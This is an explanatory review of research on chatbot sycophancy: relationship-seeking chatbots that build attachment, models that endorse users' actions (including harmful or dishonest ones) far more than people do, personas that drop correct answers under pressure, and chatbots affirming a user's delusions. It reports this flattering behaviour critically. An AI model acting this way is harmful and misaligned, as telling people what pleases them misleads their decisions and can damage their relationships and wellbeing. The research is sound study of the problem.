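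In the trial, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the sadness grew from week to week. They also became keener on having an AI companion in future. Over the same weeks, they found the chatbot less engaging and felt less understood by it. In a human friendship, excitement often fades as attachment deepens, but the sense of mutual understanding usually grows.

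The researchers found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That is lower than the 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41% (0.68 × 0.41 ≈ 0.28).

The comparison between versions is better evidence because people were assigned to them at random. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. When people talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot about emotional matters, there was one more case for every 11 people, compared with those who had neither that kind of chatbot nor emotional conversations. So returning to a chatbot is sometimes a sign of attachment without much enjoyment, and a company that counts return visits as approval will count those visits too.

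### Feeling understood by a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, examined affirmation rather than friendly manner, in five studies with 3,075 people in all. Three of the researchers had also run the experiments in which training for warmth made models less accurate. Here they kept the instructions about tone the same and varied whether the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, took the user's side.

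The researchers first asked 228 people what they wanted when they needed advice on a personal situation. People cared much more about receiving *emotional support* (understanding and care) and *esteem support* (validation and recognition of their strengths) from someone close to them than from an AI system. For practical information, they had no clear preference between the two.

In the next study, 391 people discussed a situation of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher on emotional support, by 0.54 standard deviations, and on esteem support, by 0.73. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.73 means that if you picked one user of each chatbot at random, the sycophantic chatbot's user would have given the higher score about 70% of the time. The difference on information was 0.07, which could easily be chance.

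So the sycophantic chatbot gave people what they said they mostly wanted from friends, but it is less clear which part of its replies did this. To make the other chatbot neutral, the researchers had a model remove any validating or affirming language from its replies. That may well have removed acknowledgement ("that sounds like a horrible week") along with endorsement ("you were right to walk out"). A third chatbot that acknowledged feelings without taking sides, as reply B does for the worker, might have scored as well on emotional support as the sycophantic one.

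The longest of the five studies lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that affirmation might do harm. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. It had no clear effect on how well they felt other people understood them, and the three chatbots did not differ in their effect on users' emotional well-being.

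People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. It is a difference between the two groups, not a change from where people started, so the sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it.

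The researchers' explanation is that people compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. Those with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. This gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. A separate experiment with 592 people fits the explanation. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same situation, and felt less need to talk about it further. People in the three-week study didn't spend less time with others, so if the chatbot did any harm, it was to how they experienced that time.

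A rating of the chatbot would not show any of this. A user can truthfully report that it understood them well without noticing that an evening with their sister has begun to seem like hard work.

### What people choose when they can compare

In the last of the five studies, 500 people each had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and picked one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, where chance would give a third. They mostly said that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

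These people knew what they were getting, in a sense. They had tried the alternatives, and they didn't claim that their favourite was the wisest. If someone wants to feel understood and picks the chatbot that does that best, it would be odd to say they chose badly on their own terms. But they chose after three exchanges with each chatbot, whereas the difference in social satisfaction came from weeks of use. Kirk and colleagues' participants also gave the friendly versions their biggest lead in the first conversation. Such an early choice is therefore better evidence about the first evening than about the weeks that follow.

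The other 45.4% picked something else. A developer who took the result as a reason to train one sycophantic model for everybody would give these people a chatbot they had turned down.

### What a client's rating predicts in psychotherapy

Research on chatbots covers weeks at most, but psychotherapists have compared clients' opinions with their recovery for decades. They have mostly done this by studying the *alliance*, the working relationship between therapist and client. A common definition includes agreement about the goals of therapy, agreement about the tasks, and a personal bond. Clients rate statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other." Someone can like a therapist and still think the exercises are pointless, so the alliance involves more than liking.

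*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 samples with about 30,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.278 between the client-therapist alliance and treatment outcome. That accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both measures follow a bell curve, a client with a better-than-average alliance has about a 59% chance of a better-than-average outcome.

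A contented client may rate both the therapist and the recovery highly. Flückiger and colleagues could check whether this explained the link between the two, because in some studies other people had rated the outcome. Ratings of the therapist correlated with outcome at 0.25 when clients rated their own outcome and at 0.22 when independent observers did, so contentment alone can't explain the correlation.

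Clients may also come to like their therapists because they are already getting better. Ratings from the last sessions did predict outcomes better than ratings from the first five (correlations of 0.30 and 0.22), as one would expect if recovery were affecting them. But in 66 studies, researchers also adjusted for factors such as how ill clients were at the start and how much they had improved early on, and this lowered the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22. A strong relationship probably does help people recover, but researchers can't confirm this with a randomised trial because it would be unethical to assign clients to a bad relationship.

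The link between alliance and outcome may be weaker in remote therapy, but the evidence is mixed. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024) pooled 34 samples of people who had therapy by telephone or video and found an effect of only 0.15. The effect was larger when patients rated their own outcome, which suggests that their contentment contributes to it. Flückiger and colleagues, however, found a correlation of 0.275 for therapy over the internet, almost the same as in person.

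Clients' ratings of a therapist also correlate much more strongly with each other than with recovery. *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) pools studies in which clients rated how well their therapist dealt with cultural differences. These ratings correlated at 0.75 with measures such as the therapeutic alliance and clients' satisfaction, but at only 0.29 with outcome. High marks on several scales may therefore reflect a single good impression of the therapist.

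### Satisfied clients who didn't improve

Satisfaction with treatment is closer to a thumbs-up than the alliance is, and its link with recovery varies widely between studies. In *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8*, a study of mental health outpatients, more satisfied clients had larger drops in symptoms, with a correlation of about 0.36. *A Web-Based Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Intervention* describes a course for university students with anxiety and depression. Of the 125 who rated it, 90.4% were satisfied overall, and those who improved little were as satisfied as those who improved a lot.

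With nine in ten students satisfied, there was little variation for improvement to explain, so a harsher scale might have been more informative. But *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* cites two earlier studies in which patients who got worse were as likely to be satisfied as those who got better. It takes this as a reason to doubt that symptoms are a full measure of success. That could be right, since clients value things that a symptom questionnaire leaves out, but people may also be grateful to anyone who has been kind to them for months.

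A client's rating may not tell us which therapist is best, even when it predicts that client's recovery. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* reports that a client's rating of the relationship was related to how that client fared, but therapists whom clients generally rated highly did not have better results than others. Perhaps results depend on how well a particular client and therapist suit each other, which an average over clients hides. If the same is true of chatbots, a high average rating for emotional support would be a poor reason to give everyone the same chatbot.

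People's preferences carry some information about what will help them. According to *The impact of patient choice on uptake adherence and outcomes* (2025), patients with depression who could choose their treatment did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations) and dropped out less often than those who couldn't. They may have known what would suit them, or having a choice may have made them more committed.

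### Judging support by what a person can do afterwards

Wang and colleagues propose judging emotional support by how well it leaves a person able to manage their emotions, cope actively with problems, make their own decisions, and stay connected with other people. They still want a chatbot to understand and comfort people, but they think someone who uses one for months should end up at least as capable as before.

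They describe a user at session *k* by two things, a passing emotion *e* and a set of lasting capacities *c*. The user's state at the next session depends on the present state, the conversation, and whatever happens in between:

s(k+1) = Φ(s(k), d(k), ε(k)), where s(k) = (e(k), c(k)).

Here *d* is the conversation, ε stands for outside stresses such as an illness or an argument at work, and Φ is the unknown rule that connects them. A conversation can improve *e* and damage *c*, which Wang and colleagues call the *comfort trap*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lonely man starts a bad evening at 4 on a ten-point mood scale and a chatbot lifts him to 7. If relying on it lowers his starting point by 0.2 each week, after ten weeks he starts at 2 and ends at 5. He can truthfully report every night that the chatbot made him feel three points better, although he now ends the evening only one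 point above where he used to start.

A fair measure has to allow for bad luck, since someone who has just lost a job will probably do worse whatever a chatbot tells them. Wang and colleagues therefore compare a person's capacities with those expected of someone with the same starting point and stresses. They also track the share of times people turn to the chatbot when upset. If a woman has ten bad evenings and turns to the chatbot on seven, turns to a friend on two and goes for a long walk on one, her score is 0.7. They interpret this score alongside her other capacities and whether she has people to turn to, since a high score isn't bad in itself.

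Developers of systems for emotional conversation rarely look beyond whether users feel better. Wang and colleagues examined 60 papers on building or evaluating such systems, and 57 (95%) aimed at relief. None measured what users could do afterwards or followed them over time. The researchers read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed papers that did more.

Some evidence suggests that capacities matter for recovery. Simply Psychology's *Emotional Changes & Outcomes In Psychotherapy* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis in which better emotion regulation correlated with improvement in treatment for anxiety at 0.37. This is somewhat higher than the figure for the alliance, but the two aren't quite comparable, because managing fear better is part of recovering from anxiety. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which repeated reassurance kept depressed people brooding.

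Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot designed this way helps people more. Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and expect such a chatbot to give equal or slightly less relief in the moment. Following people for months would also require a lot of private information about them.

A deeper objection is that the proposal replaces the person's opinion of their own support with somebody else's idea of a capable life. A man of eighty who has outlived his friends may rather spend a pleasant hour with a chatbot than practice making new ones. The proposal allows this, since it treats reliance as compatible with autonomy when a person chooses it freely, directs it by their own goals and judges the results. It also lets users adjust the limits. Building lasting capacities is not a relevant aim for the woman in the hospice.

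Measuring capacities also relies on the rater, because researchers mostly have to ask people whether they feel connected to others or stand by a decision. They would be asking the same person a different question later.

### What is final and what is a forecast

On the night after his father's funeral, a man writes to a chatbot for an hour, then leaves a comment: "I feel calmer. You understood what he was like. I'll be able to face my brother tomorrow."

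If he is sincere, nobody can correct him about feeling calmer or feeling understood. "You understood what he was like" is a slightly stronger claim, and he would have reason to take it back if he noticed that the chatbot had only repeated his own phrases. His remark about his brother is a forecast. It may be a good one, since he knows himself and his brother, but he made it while he was calm, and he will be able to judge it better by the following evening.

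A thumbs-up would have covered all three remarks. A company can safely read it as "he felt better tonight", but reading it as "this kind of reply helps people through a bereavement" relies on the forecast. Clients who have spent weeks with a therapist make such forecasts with modest success, judging by correlations of around 0.25, and a forecast based on one night's conversation is probably less accurate.

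The man can also decide that a quiet night matters more to him than dealing well with his brother tomorrow. That is a choice about what the support is for, and it is his to make as long as he isn't mistaken about the consequences.

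## Advice, where feeling better is not the aim

The man who wrote to a chatbot after his father's funeral could decide that a quiet night mattered most to him. A worker who asks whether to resign needs more than that, because the rent will still be due and a resignation sent tonight is hard to take back. Some comfort may be welcome, but the reply is good advice only if it leaves the worker with a better decision or a more accurate belief than they would otherwise have had.

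Good advice can turn out badly. If the worker waits and the firm collapses a month later, waiting was still sensible given what anyone knew at the time. Good advice also doesn't have to change anyone's mind. Agreeing with a plan is a fault only when the plan is unsound, and a person with a sound plan may gain from hearing that it is sound.

Pleasure isn't part of this standard, but it can be evidence that advice meets it. When a friend shows a chess player a move that wins her opponent's queen, her delight is excellent evidence because it comes from seeing that the move works. A homeowner is just as delighted when a surveyor tells him that the crack in his kitchen wall is harmless, but his delight isn't evidence that the surveyor is right, since he can't check and would have been equally pleased if the surveyor were wrong.

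### What the person can't see when rating

Most people who ask for advice are more like the homeowner than the chess player. Even a year from now, the worker will know only how one choice turned out, not how the other would have. It is also hard to notice what an adviser left out, because the advice doesn't feel incomplete if nobody mentions that the letter could wait a week.

People do act on such advice. Lee's (2026) essay *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group (about 80 people) said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey didn't establish whether they decided well, or whether they had already made up their minds.

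### How often models take the asker's side

Cheng and colleagues measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done or plan to do. They gave 11 models 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. Another model then labelled each answer by whether it explicitly approved or disapproved of the asker's actions. The measure was:

endorsement rate = approving answers / (approving answers + disapproving answers).

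The rate was 39.1% for people and between 77.2% and 94.3% for the models, which averaged about 87%. Cheng and colleagues describe the models' rate as 48% higher, but this is the difference in percentage points. The models' average rate was more than twice the rate for people. The 49% in the paper's summary also seems to be a difference in percentage points.

The measure leaves out every answer that did not explicitly take a side, which was 68.5% of people's answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's, depending on the model. The researchers excluded these answers because two human checkers agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer explicitly approved or disapproved, but only 49% of the time once they also had to identify implicit approval and neutrality.

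Based on the counts that Cheng and colleagues list in an appendix to an earlier version of their paper, people explicitly approved in about 12% of all their answers and disapproved in 19%. The models approved in 11% to 40% and disapproved in only 2% to 7%. So some models approved no more often than people did, but all of them were much less likely to disapprove.

Popular Reddit comments aren't always right, and they may be harsher than good advice should be. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from the forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing cases where the community had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

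A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto documents for a university. The endorsement rate averaged 47% and ranged from 22% to 71%. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

### What approval did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such approval affects the person who receives it. In two of them, 1,605 people each imagined being the asker in one of four quarrels from the forum. In one quarrel, a man visiting his brother at Christmas tells relatives that his own wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The forum had blamed all four askers, though participants didn't know this. Some participants read a reply that cleared the asker, and others read one that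 blamed the asker.

Participants who read the approving reply thought they were more in the right, by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.39) and 1.55 in the other. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.34 and 1.04 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

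Yet people rated the approving replies 0.64 and 0.90 points higher in quality. If the forum was right about these four quarrels, people preferred the worse advice.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. People whose chatbot approved rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than people whose chatbot disapproved, and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher and said they were more likely to use it again. A developer who looked only at the ratings of the chatbot would have missed the effect on how people saw their own conduct, which was more than twice as large as the effect on those ratings.

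The ratings in this third experiment are harder to call mistaken. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose quarrels in which a reasonable person could take either side, such as one over going to an ex-partner's art show without telling one's current partner. They instructed one chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A user who had done little wrong had good reason to mark the second chatbot down.

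The experiment therefore compares two one-sided advisers. It can't show how far either moved people from what they would have thought on their own. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

The approving chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often than the disapproving one did, and it raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages. Few users seem to have noticed. In written comments, 7% of the approving chatbot's users called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the disapproving one.

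Distrust of AI didn't protect people either. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Participants rated the replies 0.64 points higher in quality when they thought a person had written them. But approval in the replies influenced both groups about equally, so a low rating doesn't mean that the advice had no effect.

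### Firm advisers and satisfied users

A chatbot can lose its users' approval without condemning them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one model, GPT-5.4-mini, to adopt three personas. They told the *objective* persona to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and change its position only if the user gave a good reason. The *soft-sycophantic* persona was supportive and disagreed only gently, and the *hard-sycophantic* persona put agreement above accuracy. A *baseline* version had no such instructions.

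On ordinary knowledge questions, all four scored between 53% and 54.3%. On questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective persona ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona with 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona with 8.7%.

Naveed and Fain next had 200 people talk with one of the personas about three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective persona averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline. People also trusted it less than the baseline. The two sycophantic personas did no better than the baseline on any of these measures.

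Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Nobody in the discussions saw a chatbot defend or abandon a correct answer, and a question about the working week has no objectively correct answer. The instructions also changed both the chatbot's manner and its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked either. The results do show that a developer who chose between these personas by user satisfaction would have rejected the one that best defended correct answers under pressure.

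People who talked to the objective persona also became less sure of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. This difference was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Losing some confidence on a contested question may be a sign of good advice, even though it is rarely pleasant.

In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. A separate language model marked the drafts from 0 to 5, and scores rose by about 0.3 points on average. After allowing for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference between the personas in the final emails' scores. Based on their confidence intervals, any difference from the baseline was probably no more than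 about 0.2 points.

If an email turns out equally well with any of the personas, it makes sense to prefer a pleasant one. But a short complaint is easy to write, and an adviser's firmness probably matters more when the first draft contains a serious mistake.

### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

Lee also describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its usual behaviour. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer messages that explored their own thinking in more depth. The popular model had much the same effects as the affirming one.

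So the affirming chatbot did better when Hall and Hart asked about enjoyment, and the challenging one did better when they asked about learning. As in the four-week trial of friendly chatbots, a single thumbs-up would have hidden this difference.

As Lee points out, the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. People can feel they have learned a lot when they haven't, and they may write long messages to defend themselves as well as to think. The results are a reason to ask people what they learned, but their answers would also need checking.

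### Sycophantic advice that brought people together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, which none of the experiments above did. About 1,500 Americans each completed ten of thirty tasks, such as dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions affected how much participants earned.

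People said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. For some tasks the chatbot was an ordinary one, and for others it had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it drew the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 standard deviations that separated the two groups without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted the opposite, that it would push people further in the directions they already favoured.

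Two people who disagree about how much to give a stranger can move closer together without either making a wiser choice. The best evidence of better decisions therefore comes from the tasks with a correct answer, where the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations.

Part of the convergence may also be mechanical. Three tasks offered only two options, where anything that makes choices more random will bring the groups' choices closer together. When the researchers measured people's confidence in an option instead of their choice in those tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations, still clearly above zero.

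With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and people's choices no longer converged. Their choices were about as far apart as with no chatbot, so the extra sycophancy removed the benefit without measurably pushing choices further apart.

People also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. In this experiment, people therefore approved more of the better adviser, but the difference was so small that it took about 10,000 conversations to detect. The difference between the two underlying models was larger, with people rating GPT-5.2 more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points.

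### How biased advice can still inform

A biased adviser can be useful to someone who knows about the bias. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to side with them and allow for that bias.

Suppose a chatbot endorses 95% of good plans and 70% of bad ones. Two workers are in the same situation. One thinks there is a 60% chance that resigning is right, and leans towards it. The other puts that chance at 40%, and leans towards staying. Each tells the chatbot which way they lean. In fact, resigning would be a mistake.

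If both workers know how freely the chatbot endorses bad plans, an endorsement raises their confidence in their own plan only from 60% to 67%, while an objection lowers it to 20%. The chatbot objects more often to the worker who is wrong. On average, the first worker ends up 53% confident that resigning is right, and the second 35% confident. The gap between them narrows from 20 points to 18.

If both workers wrongly believe the chatbot endorses only 10% of bad plans, an endorsement raises their confidence to 93%. They then end up at 68% and 11% on average, a gap of 57 points. The chatbot behaves the same way in both cases, and only the workers' opinion of it has changed.

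Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot drew people together more if they used AI tools at least weekly. This fits the explanation, since frequent users may know better how agreeable chatbots are, but they probably differ from others in many other ways too. People also seem unlikely to allow for flattery as well in a painful quarrel as when estimating a tax bill.

### More agreeable than what?

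The experiments on quarrels and money had more similar results than their headlines suggest, since in both, more agreement from the chatbot left people closer to their original views. Cheng and colleagues found that people were surer of themselves with an approving chatbot than with a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings were 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one.

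The disagreement is about whether sycophantic advice is worse than none. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may be, but they couldn't test this because they had no group without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann tested it and found that ordinary chatbots helped a little on average in the decisions they studied.

The chatbots also differed in how sycophantic they were. Even the more sycophantic one in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gave nearly a quarter of its considerations against the user's leaning, so users still had opposing points to weigh. The approving chatbot in the quarrel experiment had instructions to side with the user throughout. That wasn't unrealistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at close to the same rates when Cheng and colleagues gave them the same conversations.

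The kind of decision probably matters as well. Someone estimating a tax bill has given the chatbot all the relevant facts and has little pride at stake, whereas someone asking whether they wronged a friend has told only their side and is relieved to hear that they did nothing wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann found similar convergence in moral and non-moral tasks, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But their moral tasks were decisions such as how much to give a stranger, and none asked people to judge their own past behaviour. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is involved.

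Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, most of them with money attached, whereas Cheng and colleagues recorded opinions and intentions. Nobody followed up to see whether Cheng's participants apologised. Their intentions to make amends could fade within a day, or a small difference in intention could decide whether someone ever calls the other person.

The ratings are also consistent with each other if approval rises as a chatbot becomes less confrontational and then levels off. People preferred approval to condemnation in the quarrels, and the baseline to the objective persona in the policy discussions. But Naveed and Fain found that making the baseline more sycophantic did not increase approval, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that it slightly reduced it. In Hall and Hart's experiment, the popular model did about as well as the affirming one. An exception is the research on emotional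 support, where just over half of people chose a sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones.

Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already have reached roughly the amount of agreement that users like best. They tested 102 other models, and all gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, with no clear rise in this imbalance since 2024. If they are right, user approval would help explain why chatbots are agreeable, but wouldn't make them increasingly agreeable. Nobody has yet tested the whole range of agreement in one experiment, and the studies used different models and scales.

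Where approval has levelled off, it is a very poor guide to accuracy. People were about as satisfied with the hard-sycophantic persona as with the baseline, although the persona kept 8.7% of its answers correct under pressure, compared with 59.6% for the baseline. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to prefer the baseline.

### Whether pleasant criticism is easier to accept

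Pleasure might still deserve some credit if people accept criticism more readily from a pleasant adviser. The onlookers who rated gentler replies to Reddit quarrels expected this, but they were only predicting how someone else would react. A few experiments on advice have partly tested the idea, and so far none clearly supports it.

The most direct test is one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which 804 people read either a plain or a friendly version of the same verdict. The plain criticism of the man who announced the pregnancy called his actions "poorly thought out". The friendly version opened with "Hey there", offered to be honest as a friend would, and ended with a heart. If friendliness makes criticism more persuasive, people who read the friendly criticism should have been more willing to make amends.

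According to Cheng and colleagues' figures, people were only 0.12 points more willing to follow the friendly critic's advice on the seven-point scale (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.43). They trusted the critic's moral character more, by 0.41 points (0.04 to 0.78). So they may have thought better of the friendly critic without being much more inclined to follow the advice.

This doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The participants were imagining somebody else's quarrel, and people who have actually behaved badly may be more defensive and so need a gentle tone more. The friendly version also softened the verdict a little, which could have offset any gain from its warmth.

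Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether opposing arguments and plain facts changed people's minds more when the chatbot had also offered more arguments for the user's leaning. They found no sign of this effect, which they call a "spoonful of sugar". This is only weak evidence about flattery, because they didn't vary the mix of arguments and facts at random, and because arguments for the user's leaning are different from compliments.

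Naveed and Fain's email study had a similar result. Its soft-sycophantic persona was told to acknowledge the user's perspective before raising concerns, much as managers are advised to do. People lengthened their emails by about 7 words on average after its feedback, compared with 15 after feedback from the objective persona. Gentle feedback didn't make people revise more, though it may have contained fewer criticisms to act on. Longer emails also weren't detectably better.

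These participants had all agreed to take part in a study, and most would have read to the end whatever the tone. Cheng and colleagues even made readers of the imagined quarrels go through the text one paragraph at a time. At home, people can stop reading at the first unwelcome sentence. A pleasant manner might therefore help by keeping them in the conversation, even if it makes the criticism no more persuasive.

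To test this, researchers could give people the same criticism in a plain or a friendly tone, let them leave whenever they liked, and ask a week later whether they had apologised. Suppose 70 out of 100 people read the plain version to the end, 90 out of 100 finish the friendly one, and a third of those who finish either version apologise. The friendly tone would produce about 30 apologies per 100 people instead of 23. Ratings collected at the end of the conversation might not show this benefit at all, because people who left early wouldn't have given a rating.

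## Requests that ask for comfort and advice at once

A worker who asks after a bad day whether to resign tonight needs sound advice and probably wants some kindness too. Comfort and advice have to meet different standards, but a single thumbs-up covers both. The worker's relief is good evidence that the comfort worked but poor evidence that the plan is sound.

### Scoring the three replies

Replies A and B are equally warm, but A tells the worker to resign tonight, while B mentions the rent and says the resignation letter can wait a week. Reply C gives B's warnings without the warmth.

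Suppose the worker scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it acknowledged the hurt. A careers adviser who knows the worker's finances scores the soundness of the course each reply endorsed. The worker also gives an overall mark, and half of it comes from acknowledgement, a fifth from soundness, and the rest from agreement, meaning whether the reply supported what the worker already wanted to do (10 if it did, 0 if it didn't):

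approval = 0.5 × acknowledgement + 0.2 × soundness + 0.3 × agreement.

With invented scores, the results are:

| Reply | Acknowledgement | Soundness | Agreement | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 10 | 7.9 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 0 | 6.1 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2.6 |

A comes first by nearly two points, although B acknowledged the hurt just as well and gave much better advice.

With these scores, A leads only because of the agreement term, which reflects what the worker already wanted to do. B equals A on acknowledgement and beats it on soundness, so no weighting of those two scores would put A ahead.

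A preference for A over C is easier to defend. If only acknowledgement and soundness count, A scores higher than C when acknowledgement makes up more than about 46% of the mark. Sensible people could disagree about whether it should count for that much, since they could disagree about whether a kind reply with bad advice is better than a reply that gives good advice but lacks kindness. Nobody has to make that choice when B is available, because B offers both kindness and good advice.

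A may also soothe the worker more than B does, because it ends the doubt. But the extra relief depends on a claim that may well be false, as it did for the woman whose friend dismissed the lump in her breast.

### Acknowledging a feeling and endorsing what comes with it

Anderson and colleagues contrast empathic support with *epistemic* endorsement, which accepts a belief as true, and *normative* endorsement, which approves of an attitude or a plan. The worker may believe that the colleague won the promotion through favouritism. "They cheated you" endorses that belief, and "you should walk out" endorses the plan. "It must hurt to lose out after so many years" offers empathic support without endorsing either.

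One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an honest speaker could still say the sentence after learning that the belief was false. If the colleague turns out to have had the better record, the speaker could still say that losing out hurts, but could no longer say "they cheated you."

This works well for sadness and disappointment. It is harder to apply to guilt, anger and fear, because guilt implies that I did wrong, anger that somebody wronged me, and fear that I am in danger. Calling one of these feelings reasonable partly accepts the claim behind it.

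A grieving woman writes, "I should have called an ambulance." Her mother had complained of a headache one evening, and the woman told her to lie down. Her mother died of a stroke that night. Most friends would tell the woman there was nothing she could have done, which is kind but possibly untrue, since an ambulance might have saved her mother.

She claims both that calling would have helped and that she is to blame for not calling. A careful reply can leave the first claim open and reject the second, because she thought it was a headache, as most people would have. That comforts her without saying anything false. But if she had noticed her mother's speech slurring and gone to bed anyway, "you couldn't have known" would be false. The reply could still acknowledge how painful that is to live with, but it couldn't honestly clear her of blame. If she only wants to talk about her mother, the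 reply doesn't need to judge whether she was at fault, but if she asks outright, she will probably take silence as a yes.

A woman learns that her husband has lent their savings to his brother without asking her. An assistant can acknowledge her anger by saying, "It sounds as if finding out afterwards was the worst part." If it says, "He betrayed you," it takes her side against someone who isn't there to answer. It could say more cautiously that he did something serious if he knew she would object, but she may well overlook the "if" while she is angry.

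Taking sides is sometimes the careful choice. If a woman writes that her husband hit her, "it sounds as if you feel hurt" would be a dreadful answer, because she should hear that what he did was wrong. Endorsing a user's view is a fault only when the facts don't support it, and in most quarrels a chatbot has only one side's account.

Chatbots seem to handle this kind of conversation poorly. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships. Spirituality, at 38%, was the only other topic that stood out.

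A man who has hardly slept for a week writes that his neighbours are signalling to each other about him with their porch lights. "That sounds terrifying" passes the test above, because his fear is real whatever the lights mean. He may still take it as confirmation of his false belief. Anderson and colleagues draw on press reports of people who slid into delusions while talking to chatbots. Some had said they were afraid or unsure about what was happening to them, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation. Relatives who later read the conversations said that ordinary supportive phrases had become part of the person's evidence.

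These are extreme cases, and we can't tell from press reports how common they are. But they show that whether a reply endorses something depends on what the reader takes from it as well as on its wording. A reply to the grieving daughter can leave a good deal unsaid, while a reply to this man has to express disagreement along with sympathy, offer a more ordinary explanation such as timers or passing cats, and encourage him to talk to somebody he trusts. He may like that reply less than one that only echoes his alarm.

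### What the words of a message reveal

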